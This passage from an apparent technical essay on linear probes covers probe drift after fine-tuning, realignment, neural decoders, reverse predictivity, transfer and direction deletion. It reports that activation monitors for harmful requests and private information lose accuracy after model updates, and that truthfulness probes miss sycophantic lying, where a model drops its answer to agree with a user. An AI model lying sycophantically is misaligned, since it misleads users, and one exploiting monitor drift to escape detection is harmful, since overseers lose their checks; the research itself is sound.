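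Suppose, with invented figures, that correcting the shift and scale raised the fixed probe's accuracy from 0.714 to 0.730, adding a rotation raised it to 0.770, and a general linear map raised it to 0.790. The rotation would then account for about half of the 0.078 gap, and stretching or shearing for another quarter. If even the general map left the probe at 0.730, the researcher would suspect overfitting in the original probe, a poor estimate of the map, or a nonlinear change.

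*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) reports that a rotation corrected only about half of the drift in probes during continued training. Correcting the rest required a further change that was not a rotation and involved roughly 16 to 64 dimensions. This is the most direct evidence here that training does more than rotate representations. The paper also describes another failure, in which refitted probes lost accuracy too, so no realignment could have repaired the original probes.

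*Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) provides the broadest comparison of all three kinds of probe. Duan trained linear probes on two language models to detect harmful requests, private information, high-stakes situations and prompts that a model should refuse, then applied them unchanged after routine updates to the models. Quantisation had little effect, with median changes in AUROC between −0.002 and −0.006. Fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains small low-rank additions to the weights, lowered AUROC by at least 0.05 in 43% of tests. The probes for private information were the most fragile, with AUROC falling by at least 0.05 in 57% of all their tests, compared with 8% for the refusal probes.

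In 42 tests, refitting the probes recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUROC. Duan also used unlabelled prompts to estimate maps from the updated activations back to the original ones, then applied the old probes to the mapped activations. By Duan's criterion, this repaired all 111 probes that needed it. The criterion is lenient, requiring a probe to regain only half of its lost AUROC, but the medians suggest nearly full recovery. For private information, the fixed probes' AUROC had fallen by 0.13 to 0.15 from an initial 0.855, and mapping the activations brought it back to between 0.853 and 0.861. Random rotations and maps fitted to mismatched pairs of activations made the probes much worse.

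These losses can't come from shifts or uniform rescaling alone, because neither changes AUROC. Duan suggests that fine-tuning rotates the internal coordinates, but the repair results don't show how much of the recovery came from rotation and how much from stretching. As with transfer between models, the more flexible the map, the closer realignment comes to refitting the probe to its own old scores.

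Reinforcement learning doesn't always cause drift. In a preliminary run, Tsatsos applied probes for harmful requests to checkpoints trained by reinforcement learning alone. The activations had an average cosine similarity of at least 0.9998 with those of the base models, and the probes' AUROC changed by at most 0.002. Tsatsos rightly draws no general conclusion from this, because the models changed too little to show whether probes still work after larger changes.

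### Probes that nobody fits

Chandrasekhar and Melnyk avoid the problem of an overfitted first probe by using the random directions mentioned earlier, which they call passive probes. They measure how strongly the scores of 256 such probes correlate with a property of the inputs.

The property in their experiments is eventual difficulty, the error the fully trained network will make on each input. They trained networks on three tasks: estimating which way surfaces face in photographs of rooms, classifying small images into 100 categories, and filling in the missing centre of an image. At each checkpoint, they also fitted a ridge regression probe to predict eventual difficulty. The table shows squared correlations averaged over five training runs.

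| Task | Passive, before training | Passive, after | Refitted, before training | Refitted, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surface direction | 0.018 | 0.026 | 0.093 | 0.187 |
| Classification | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.011 | 0.189 |
| Filling in images | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.062 | 0.201 |

In classification, difficulty became about 17 times as recoverable by a refitted probe, but its recoverability by the passive probes hardly changed. In the other two tasks, both kinds of probe improved.

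Passive probes respond to rotation quite differently from a fixed probe fitted to the property. Let H be the matrix whose rows are the activation vectors, and e the list of difficulties with their mean subtracted. For a probe with direction a, the covariance with difficulty is proportional to e·Ha. Averaged over random directions with independent standard normal coordinates, its square is

average of (e·Ha)² = e·HHᵀe.

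HHᵀ contains the dot products between activation vectors, so rotating the activations doesn't change it. If training only rotated the activations, each passive probe's readings would change, but the expected average over all the probes would not. That average therefore can't show whether the units are special or detect a rotation as drift.

The passive correlations reflect how much of the activations' variation is related to the property. Stretching the activations along the direction that carries difficulty would raise these correlations but would not improve an unpenalised refitted probe.

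This also helps explain the small numbers in the table. If the 192 units in the classification network varied equally in all directions, a random direction's squared correlation would average about 0.189/192, or 0.001. The measured value of 0.002 isn't far above that. The surface-direction network has 128 units at the layer studied, and the same calculation gives 0.0015. The measured value is nearly 18 times as high, which suggests that difficulty in this network lies largely along directions with a lot of variation.

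Chandrasekhar and Melnyk also tested probes from which they had removed every direction that the network's final readout uses. The pattern was broadly similar, with gains in the two regression tasks and no clear gain in classification. Some of the information about difficulty therefore accumulated in directions that the readout does not use.

### Decoders across recording days

For years, neuroscientists have compared decoders across time. They call the change in the neural code representational drift. In a 2017 study by Driscoll and colleagues, mice ran through a T-shaped maze while researchers recorded neurons in the posterior parietal cortex, an area involved in guiding movement. According to *Changes in perceptual sampling contribute to representational drift*, the neurons gradually changed which parts of the maze they responded to most, even in mice that had already mastered the task.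 Decoders trained on one day did progressively worse on more distant days.

A decoder could fail on a later day simply because researchers mistook one neuron for another. *Stable task information from an unstable neural population* therefore used only neurons identified with high confidence on every day compared, and still found that performance fell as the gap between days grew. It also notes that many different linear decoders fit a single day's data about equally well. The one a researcher happens to get may miss a direction that would have stayed useful for weeks. Fitting one decoder to several days at once can reveal whether such a direction exists.

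Declining recording quality would also look like drift. *Representations in human primary visual cortex drift over time* tested for this with brain scans of people who viewed natural scenes in many sessions over a year. Its models predicted brain responses from images, the reverse of decoding. Predictions got worse as the number of sessions between the training and test data grew. But models fitted in one session predicted responses in the next equally well throughout the year, so a steady decline in recording quality can't explain the worsening predictions.

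How long a fixed decoder stays accurate depends on what it decodes. *Representational drift changes the encoding of fast and slow-varying natural scene features* (Wang, de Laittre and colleagues, 2026) cites odour decoders that fell to chance after about a month and a decoder of mouse visual cortex that could still identify one-second segments of a film after weeks. The paper's own decoders distinguished single frames, 33 milliseconds apart, with about 99% accuracy, but 90 minutes later their performance had fallen by roughly 50%. The loss was five to six times as great for fast local motion as for slowly changing scenery. These decoders read a learned embedding of the neural activity, so part of the loss may have arisen in the embedding.

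The cause of drift is still disputed. Wang and colleagues describe work by Sadeh and Clopath that links much of the apparent drift in visual cortex to changes in arousal and running. *Coordinated Representational Drift Across the Mouse Cortex* looked for a similar link in mice moving through a maze. Drift was uniform along the maze, but if behaviour were the cause, it should have been strongest where behaviour had changed most. Both findings could be right, since they concern different brain areas and tasks.

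One proposed cause of drift, day-to-day change in how excitable neurons are, would leave each neuron's role intact. In the simulations of *Representational drift without synaptic plasticity*, these changes make population activity less similar over time, which could lower the accuracy of a fixed decoder, but no neuron changes what the study calls its coding angle. If real drift worked this way, rescaling each neuron separately, without mixing neurons, would repair the decoder.

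That suggests testing artificial networks by realigning an old probe with two maps, one that only rescales and shifts each unit and one that also rotates. If the first map worked as well as the second, the units would have kept their roles in the code that the probe reads. If only the second worked, the property would have moved to different mixtures of units.

A decoder can also follow drift without labels. *Statistics of cortical representational drift can enable robust readout* presents a model that keeps updating its decoder using only regularities in the neural activity. The updated decoder can still read a drifting population long after a fixed decoder would have fallen to chance. The model is meant as a best-case benchmark, not a description of how the brain works.

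### Fixed and fitted readouts across layers

The same ambiguity arises between the layers of one network. The "logit lens", a common way to interpret a transformer's middle layers, applies the model's final readout to them as a fixed probe. If the readout gives poor answers, the middle layer may lack the information, or may hold it in coordinates that later layers convert into those the readout uses. Fitting a separate map for each layer can recover the information in the second case, but the result no longer shows what the model's own readout would produce from that layer.

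Even when a model answers wrongly, its final-layer readout can retain enough information to identify the right answer. Ravulapalli and Chadha give an example with two possible answers. The first always scores 0, while the second scores −2 if it is wrong and −1 if it is right. The model therefore always chooses the first answer, but the second answer's score is enough to determine which one is correct.

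They tested for a real loss in Pythia-1.4B by fitting one decoder to the final hidden vector and another to the scores of the 25 candidate words. On questions that the fully trained model got wrong, the hidden-vector decoder was 14% accurate and the score decoder was 18% accurate, so the hidden vector gave no detectable advantage. But with only 20 training examples per word, the decoders could have missed a modest difference.

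Refitting a probe at every layer doesn't settle whether a layer with lower accuracy has lost information. In the same model, the accuracy gap between probes on the best layer and the final layer grew steadily during training, reaching 0.317. The correct word may be harder for a linear probe to extract from the final layer with a limited number of labelled examples, so Ravulapalli and Chadha don't infer that the layer has lost the information.

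## What a successful probe direction amounts to

When a refitted probe succeeds, some direction in the activations predicts the property. That direction may account for most of the variation in the layer or very little of it. It may predict the property for every kind of input or only for the kind the researcher tested, and the model may not depend on it.

### Why random features are often enough

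A probe can succeed even on an untrained network. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* added a vector to a language model's activations at one of nine sentences, then fitted a probe at the end of the prompt to identify which sentence it was. In an untrained 32-billion-parameter network, the probe was right 37.2% of the time, compared with 11.3% for a probe fitted to shuffled labels.

Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, report a more extreme case. They fitted probes to recover the positions of people and animals in cartoon scenes. The probes reached an R² of 0.95 with an untrained ResNet-50, slightly above the 0.93 they reached with the trained version.

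The theory of random features explains how this can happen. Suppose that each unit computes a function ψ of the input x, drawn at random from some large family. For many properties z, there are coefficients β such that

z(x) = average over the family of β(ψ)ψ(x).

A layer with d units is a random sample of d functions from this family. A probe that gives each unit the weight β(ψ)/d computes a sample average, which approaches z(x) as d grows. Averaged over random draws of the units, the probe's mean squared error is at most K²B²/d, where K is the largest activation a unit can produce and B² is the average of β². This result doesn't require training the units to represent z.

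The number of units this takes depends on the property. A property that changes abruptly with small changes in the input needs large coefficients, so B² is large and d must be too. The proof shows only that suitable weights exist, and finding them may take more labels than a researcher has. In DINOv3-B/16, a vision transformer that represents each image with 768 numbers, probes for the cartoon positions reached an R² of 0.66 before the model was trained and 0.91 after, so training helped but wasn't needed for much of the score.

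### Predicting the activations from the property

Kutluozen and colleagues therefore also run the regression backwards. They predict every unit's activation from the known properties of the input, and call the result reverse predictivity:

reverse R² = variance of the activations that the properties predict / total variance of the activations,

with both variances summed over all units.

For example, suppose one unit holds a property exactly, 99 others hold unrelated quantities, and all 100 have variance 1. A probe recovers the property perfectly, so the forward R² is 1, but the reverse R² is only 0.01. Multiplying the first unit's activation by 10 raises the reverse R² to 100/199, or about 0.5, and leaves the forward R² at 1. Rotating the activations changes neither number. Reverse predictivity therefore measures geometry in the strict sense and doesn't show whether the units are special.

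A few properties can't explain all the variance of a layer that varies in many directions. With r linearly independent properties, the reverse R² is at most the share of variance in the r largest principal components. Kutluozen and colleagues also report the reverse R² as a fraction of this ceiling. This fraction can mislead on its own. In the example with 100 equal units, the reverse R² and the ceiling are both 0.01, so the property reaches 100% of the ceiling while explaining only 1% of the layer's variance.

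The other measure, spectral concentration, rescales the r largest principal components to equal variance and computes the reverse R² again, so the components' relative sizes no longer matter. The result is the average fraction of each component's variance that the properties predict. A value near 1 means that the layer's main directions of variation are linear functions of those properties. If all the components were used, the result for uncorrelated properties would equal the sum of their forward R² values divided by the number of components, which adds nothing to the probe results.

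Kutluozen and colleagues checked these measures in a simulation. Each input was a point in a square, and a fixed layer computed 256 random cosines of its two coordinates. They then trained a network with 1,024 units per layer to output the coordinates through a linear readout.

| Network | Forward R² | Reverse R² |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with weight decay | 1.000 | 0.9935 |
| Trained without weight decay | 1.000 | 0.7841 |
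| Untrained | about 1 | about 0.2 |

A probe can't distinguish the three networks, although the coordinates account for almost all the variance in one network and a fifth of the variance in another. Kutluozen and colleagues suggest that weight decay matters because, as in the earlier ridge example, reading a low-variance direction requires large weights. Penalising large weights pushes the network to put the coordinates on high-variance directions.

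The network without weight decay came within about 0.01 of its ceiling, so the coordinates still occupied its two largest components. The remaining fifth of its variance was spread over directions that the readout did not use. Spectral concentration was less decisive in this simulation, because even the untrained network scored 0.71 at this width.

The results for real networks come from six vision transformers trained with three methods. The properties are the 12 position coordinates in the cartoon scenes, and the ranges cover all six models.

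| Measure | Trained | Untrained |
|---|---|---|
| Forward R² | 0.86–0.91 | 0.45–0.74 |
| Reverse R² | 0.17–0.26 | 0.02–0.03 |
| Share of the ceiling | 26–38% | 4–5% |
| Spectral concentration | 0.21–0.27 | 0.02–0.04 |

Training raised the reverse R² about tenfold, a much bigger change than in the forward R². The positions explain no more than about a quarter of the variance in any of these models, even though probes recover them almost completely. Among three sizes of DINOv3, the largest had the best forward R² (0.914, compared with 0.855 for the smallest) and the lowest reverse R² (0.169, compared with 0.257). A probe can therefore score better even when the positions account for a smaller share of the representation's variance. This isn't necessarily a flaw, since a general-purpose network is more useful if it represents more than the positions of cartoon animals.

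A high reverse R² isn't proof of learning either. On dSprites, a set of images of single simple shapes on plain backgrounds, the untrained DINOv3-B/16 had a reverse R² of 0.61 and the trained one 0.09. Position and size account for much of the pixel variation in such images, so a network whose representations stay close to its input can score well. When Kutluozen and colleagues encoded the properties differently, the trained and untrained networks switched rank in two of the six pairings of a transformer with a benchmark of this kind.

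They also warn that, because all these measures are linear, they give a low score to a property that is represented faithfully on a curved surface. Suppose that a layer's two units contain only the cosine and sine of the hour hand's angle on a 24-hour clock, so that only the time of day affects the layer. If the researcher codes the time as a number from 0 to 24, the reverse R² is 0.30, because a straight line fits the sine moderately well and the cosine not at all. Coding the time as a cosine and a sine raises the reverse R² to 1. A low reverse R² therefore rules out a representation that is mostly a linear function of the chosen numbers, but the representation could still be orderly and curved.

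### Training on one condition and testing on another

A probe direction may also depend on input features unrelated to the property. Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, use the example of red and blue squares and circles. Subtracting the average activation for red circles from the average for red squares gives u_red, the step from red circles to red squares. The same subtraction for blue objects gives u_blue. Their alignment score α, which they call abstraction, is the cosine of the angle between the two steps.

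The score determines how well a shape probe transfers from red to blue. Suppose that the probe uses u_red as its weights, and that the researcher centres the blue activations on their own mean. If the blue scores follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ in each class, the accuracy on blue objects is about

Φ(α‖u_blue‖ / 2σ),

where ‖u_blue‖ is the length of the blue step. With class means 4 apart and noise of 1, this is Φ(2α), the same curve as for a fixed probe after a rotation. For a shape probe, changing the colour has the same effect as turning the shape direction.

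Neuroscientists have used both quantities for some years. In a 2020 study of the hippocampus and prefrontal cortex, Bernardi and colleagues trained decoders on some experimental conditions, tested them on others, and called the result cross-condition generalisation performance. Their parallelism score is the same cosine that Yang and colleagues use. Both are stricter tests than ordinary decoding. If each of the four kinds of object activates its own unit, a decoder fitted to all four can pick out the squares, but the red and blue steps are perpendicular and transfer is at chance.

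This is why a failed transfer doesn't show that the information is absent. Write the steps as u_red = p + q and u_blue = p − q, where p is the part they share and q is the part that depends on colour. If the steps are equally long,

α = (‖p‖² − ‖q‖²) / (‖p‖² + ‖q‖²).

When α is zero, the shared part, p, is as long as the part that depends on colour. A probe trained only on red objects cannot separate the two parts, so it uses both, and their effects cancel on blue objects. A probe trained on both colours can use p alone. In the example with class means 4 apart, the probe trained on both colours is 92% accurate on each, while the red-only probe is 97.7% accurate on red and at chance on blue.

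In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) found much the same pattern in Llama-3.3-70B. They trained probes to separate true from false statements of five types: definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics. The probes transferred well between these types but scored an AUROC of only about 0.55 on sycophantic lying, in which the model drops its earlier answer to agree with the user. A probe trained on all the datasets together did well on every one, so the model's activations contained information that the narrower probes had missed.

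A probe's answers can also reverse on new data. In another of their datasets, the prompt asks the model to play a dishonest person, so a true statement counts as the lie. A probe trained on this dataset scored about 0.28 on the five ordinary types, and flipping its answers would give about 0.72. A probe that partly tracks literal truth should reverse like this, because true statements are labeled as lies in its training data but not in the five ordinary types.

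Further training can make probes transfer less well from one condition to another. Probes trained on four of the ordinary types, leaving out ethics, scored 0.74 on sycophantic lying in the base version of Llama-70B and 0.62 in the chat version. Ying and colleagues suggest that this may help explain why chat models are more sycophantic. The evidence is only correlational, and the change in probe directions could just as well be a by-product of whatever made the models sycophantic.

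Networks differ in how parallel their steps become. In the simplified linear networks that Yang and colleagues analyse, α eventually reaches 1 if either the inputs or the training targets contain no interaction between shape and colour. But when they trained a deep convolutional network on images of 3D shapes, α rose and fell during training and levelled off well below 1. They also prove that, in very wide networks, applying either of two common kinds of activation function makes the steps less parallel. Removing such functions in DINOv3 and the language model Gemma 4 raised α and made probes transfer better. The activation functions that privilege a layer's units therefore seem to make its probe directions transfer less well.

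Kutluozen and colleagues also ran a transfer test, using cartoon scenes with the same layout in two drawing styles. In DINOv3-B/16, the correlation between predicted and true positions averaged 0.91 within a style and 0.65 across styles. In the untrained network, it fell from 0.51 to 0.23. They call the contribution of training style-invariant because the gap between the two networks stayed at about 0.4. I think this is too strong. A correlation of 0.91 accounts for 83% of the variance and one of 0.65 for only 42%, so the probe explained about half as much variance across styles as within one. The untrained comparison also matters for transfer, because an untrained CLIP, another vision transformer, transferred almost as well as the trained one, with a correlation of 0.31 compared to 0.34.

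### Predicting transfer by comparing probes

When two probes are trained on different conditions, the ordinary cosine between their weights is a poor guide to whether one will transfer to the other's condition. Ying and colleagues estimate that the activations in their truthfulness datasets vary along fewer than 100 effective dimensions, in a space of 8,192. Two probes can have very different weights on the thousands of dimensions where the activations barely vary and still give almost the same scores.

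They therefore used the cosine weighted by the covariance of the new data, which equals the correlation between the two probes' scores. Across pairs of truthfulness datasets, a linear fit predicting the transferred probe's AUROC from this cosine had an R² of 0.98, compared with 0.56 for the ordinary cosine.

Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, extended the result to two smaller models, three other layers of the large model, and datasets on gender and general language tasks. The weighted cosine had an R² of at least 0.93 in every case, while the ordinary cosine's R² ranged from 0.06 to 0.72.

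They also explain the straight line. Let s be the distance between the two class means in the old probe's scores on the new data, in units of the standard deviation within a class. If the scores in each class follow a bell curve, the AUROC is Φ(s/√2). If the two classes are equally common and the best probe for the new condition separates them very well, the weighted cosine is close to

s/√(4 + s²).

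Both quantities rise steeply near s = 0 and level off as s grows, and their curves bend at similar rates. Plotting one against the other therefore gives almost a straight line, with a slope near 1/√π (about 0.56).

| s | AUROC | Weighted cosine | AUROC predicted by the straight line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.64 | 0.24 | 0.64 |
| 1 | 0.76 | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.92 | 0.71 | 0.90 |
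| 4 | 0.998 | 0.89 | 1.00 |

When a reference probe trained on the new condition is nearly perfect, its scores are almost a copy of the labels, so the weighted cosine is almost the correlation between the old probe's scores and the true labels. That correlation already measures how well the old probe performs, so the R² of 0.98 is less of a prediction than it first seems. Training the reference probe requires labels for the new condition, and anyone who has them could test the old probe on them directly. Ying and colleagues acknowledge this requirement and suggest that a reference probe found without labels might remove it.

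The result is more useful as a warning about the ordinary cosine, because researchers have taken nearly perpendicular probe weights as evidence that a model has several separate notions of truth. The weighted cosine also has limits. On the same data, R² fell to 0.79 when the reference was a difference-of-means probe, and to 0.83 when the covariance came only from variation within classes. In simulations, R² also fell when the classes overlapped heavily or differed greatly in size.

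The same theory shows why the probe trained on all the truthfulness datasets is weak evidence for a general truth direction. Ying and colleagues estimate that the best probe separates the class means by more than 20 standard deviations in every task, though the estimate may be too high because they computed it on the training half of the data. If ten datasets had ten perpendicular truth directions, each with that separation and independent noise, the sum of the directions would still give a probe with about 99.9% accuracy on every dataset. The good transfer among the five ordinary types is better evidence that they share something.

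### Deleting a direction and fitting a new probe

None of these measurements shows whether the model uses the direction. The usual test is to remove the direction by replacing each activation vector h with h − (h·ŵ)ŵ, where ŵ is the probe's weight vector scaled to length 1, and then let the model continue. Researchers tend to read a large fall in task accuracy as a sign that the model needed the property, and no fall as a sign that it didn't.

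*Refit the Probe* objects that both conclusions assume the deletion removed the property. Suppose two units each hold a copy of a yes-or-no property y, so that h = (y, y), and the probe uses only the first. Deleting the probe's direction leaves (0, y). The old probe fails, but a refitted one reads y from the second unit. The model will fail if its later layers read the first unit and behave as before if they read the second. The experiment hasn't tested whether the model can do without y in either case, because the second unit still holds it.

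The paper's main experiments used four-layer networks with 128 units per layer, from five architectures including transformers and LSTMs. The networks were trained to track the parity of a string of bits, the result of a series of permutations, or the nesting depth of brackets. Each of the 15 combinations of architecture and task had four training runs. In 58 of the 60 runs, a probe refitted after one direction was deleted had an accuracy within 0.02 of the original.

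However, deleting the direction reduced the models' own task accuracy by close to a third on brackets and by at most 4.9% on the other two tasks. Someone who had not refitted the probe might have concluded that the models need their record of bracket depth but not their record of parity.

The experiment used iterative nullspace projection to remove more of the property. This method fits a probe, deletes its direction, fits another to what remains, and repeats until the probe's accuracy falls to chance or the method has removed 100 directions. The control deletes the same number of random directions. The table shows five of the combinations. A loss of 1 means that the model's accuracy fell to chance.

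| Task and architecture | Directions deleted | Refitted probe afterwards | Chance | Model's loss | Loss with random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity, Mamba-2 | 66 | 0.517 | 0.5 | 0.972 | 0.000 |
| Permutations, Mamba-2 | 77 | 0.184 | 0.167 | 0.981 | 0.021 |
| Parity, Mamba | 72 | 0.512 | 0.5 | 0.464 | 0.000 |
| Parity, LSTM | 100 | 0.859 | 0.5 | 0.965 | 0.000 |
| Brackets, transformer | 100 | 0.314 | 0.091 | 0.932 | 0.586 |

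On parity and permutations, nine of the ten combinations lost between 0.78 and 0.98, while deleting random directions caused losses of at most 0.04. The small losses after deleting one direction were therefore misleading. The bracket results are harder to interpret because deleting 100 random directions from a layer of 128 causes a large loss by itself. When only 32 directions were deleted, the transformer lost 0.83, compared with 0.04 for random ones.

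By the paper's own argument, the larger losses show that the model depends on the deleted directions, but not that it fails without the property. In 12 of the 15 combinations, at least one run reached the limit of 100 directions before the probe fell to chance. In the LSTM on parity, a refitted probe was still 86% accurate although the model had lost nearly all its performance. The same pattern made the single deletion uninformative.

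The two Mamba-2 rows are cleaner because the deletion left little that the probe could read. But the experiment deleted the property at the last layer, where it is also the model's required answer. If only a normalisation step and a linear readout follow that layer, a model is almost bound to fail once no linear probe can find the answer. Deleting the property at an earlier layer would be a more informative test. Even at the last layer, one run of Mamba on parity was an exception, where deleting 23 directions brought the refitted probe down to 0.514 without hurting the model's performance. The later normalisation may have made the answer readable again, or the model may have used a nonlinear trace that the deletion left behind.

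The number of deleted directions also doesn't measure how many dimensions the property occupies. In the earlier example, unit A held the property plus noise and unit B held only the same noise, so the best probe subtracts B from A. Deleting that direction leaves both units with half the sum of A and B, and a refitted probe is still 69% accurate. Deleting the difference between the class means, (1, 0), instead leaves only the noise.

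The same is true of any yes-or-no property. Once the class means are equal, a linear probe fitted by least squares or logistic regression does no better than a constant guess, apart from sampling error. Deleting one well-chosen direction would therefore have been enough to stop a linear probe from detecting parity. The number of directions deleted from Mamba-2, 66, reflects the method more than the layer, because the method deletes probe weights instead of the difference between the class means.

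In their truthfulness study, Ying and colleagues used LEACE, a method that removes what a linear probe can read. After they erased one type of truth, new probes for that type fell to chance, while new probes for the other types still worked perfectly on their own data, so the types don't all depend on a single direction. But some of the new probes didn't transfer to types that the original probes had transferred to, so different types seem to share different directions.

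Preprocessing can also spoil a deletion. When a researcher fits a probe to standardised units and converts it back to the original scale, the probe gives large weights to units that barely vary. In Mamba-130M, a small pretrained model that *Refit the Probe* fine-tuned on parity, the probe's direction carried no more variance than a random one, and the model lost only 0.02% of its accuracy when that direction was deleted. It lost 89% when the iterative method deleted 256 of the layer's 768 dimensions, and Pythia-160M lost 71%. Random deletions of the same size reduced accuracy by under 3%. Only 4 of 16 combinations of model, task and run reached chance, so most of these erasures were incomplete.

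The layer where a probe is most accurate may not be the layer where deleting its direction harms the model most. On brackets, the probe on Pythia-160M was most accurate at the last layer (98.8%), but a single deletion had its largest effect four layers earlier, where it reduced performance by 30 percentage points. *Refit the Probe* also found that the deletion effect peaked at an earlier layer than probe accuracy in Mamba-130M and a larger Pythia. A researcher who deleted the direction only at the probe's most accurate layer would have missed most of the effect.

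Another way to test whether a direction matters is to add it to a model's activations. Ying and colleagues did this with truth directions in Llama-8B and measured the log ratio of the probabilities the model assigned to a correct and an incorrect answer. Directions specific to one type of truth raised this log ratio by 0.05 on average, and the direction shared by all types lowered it by 0.07. The effects are small, and the test used only factual questions, which favours the specific directions. One explanation they offer is that the shared direction is a sum of specific ones, and that a probe can read this sum but the model never uses it.
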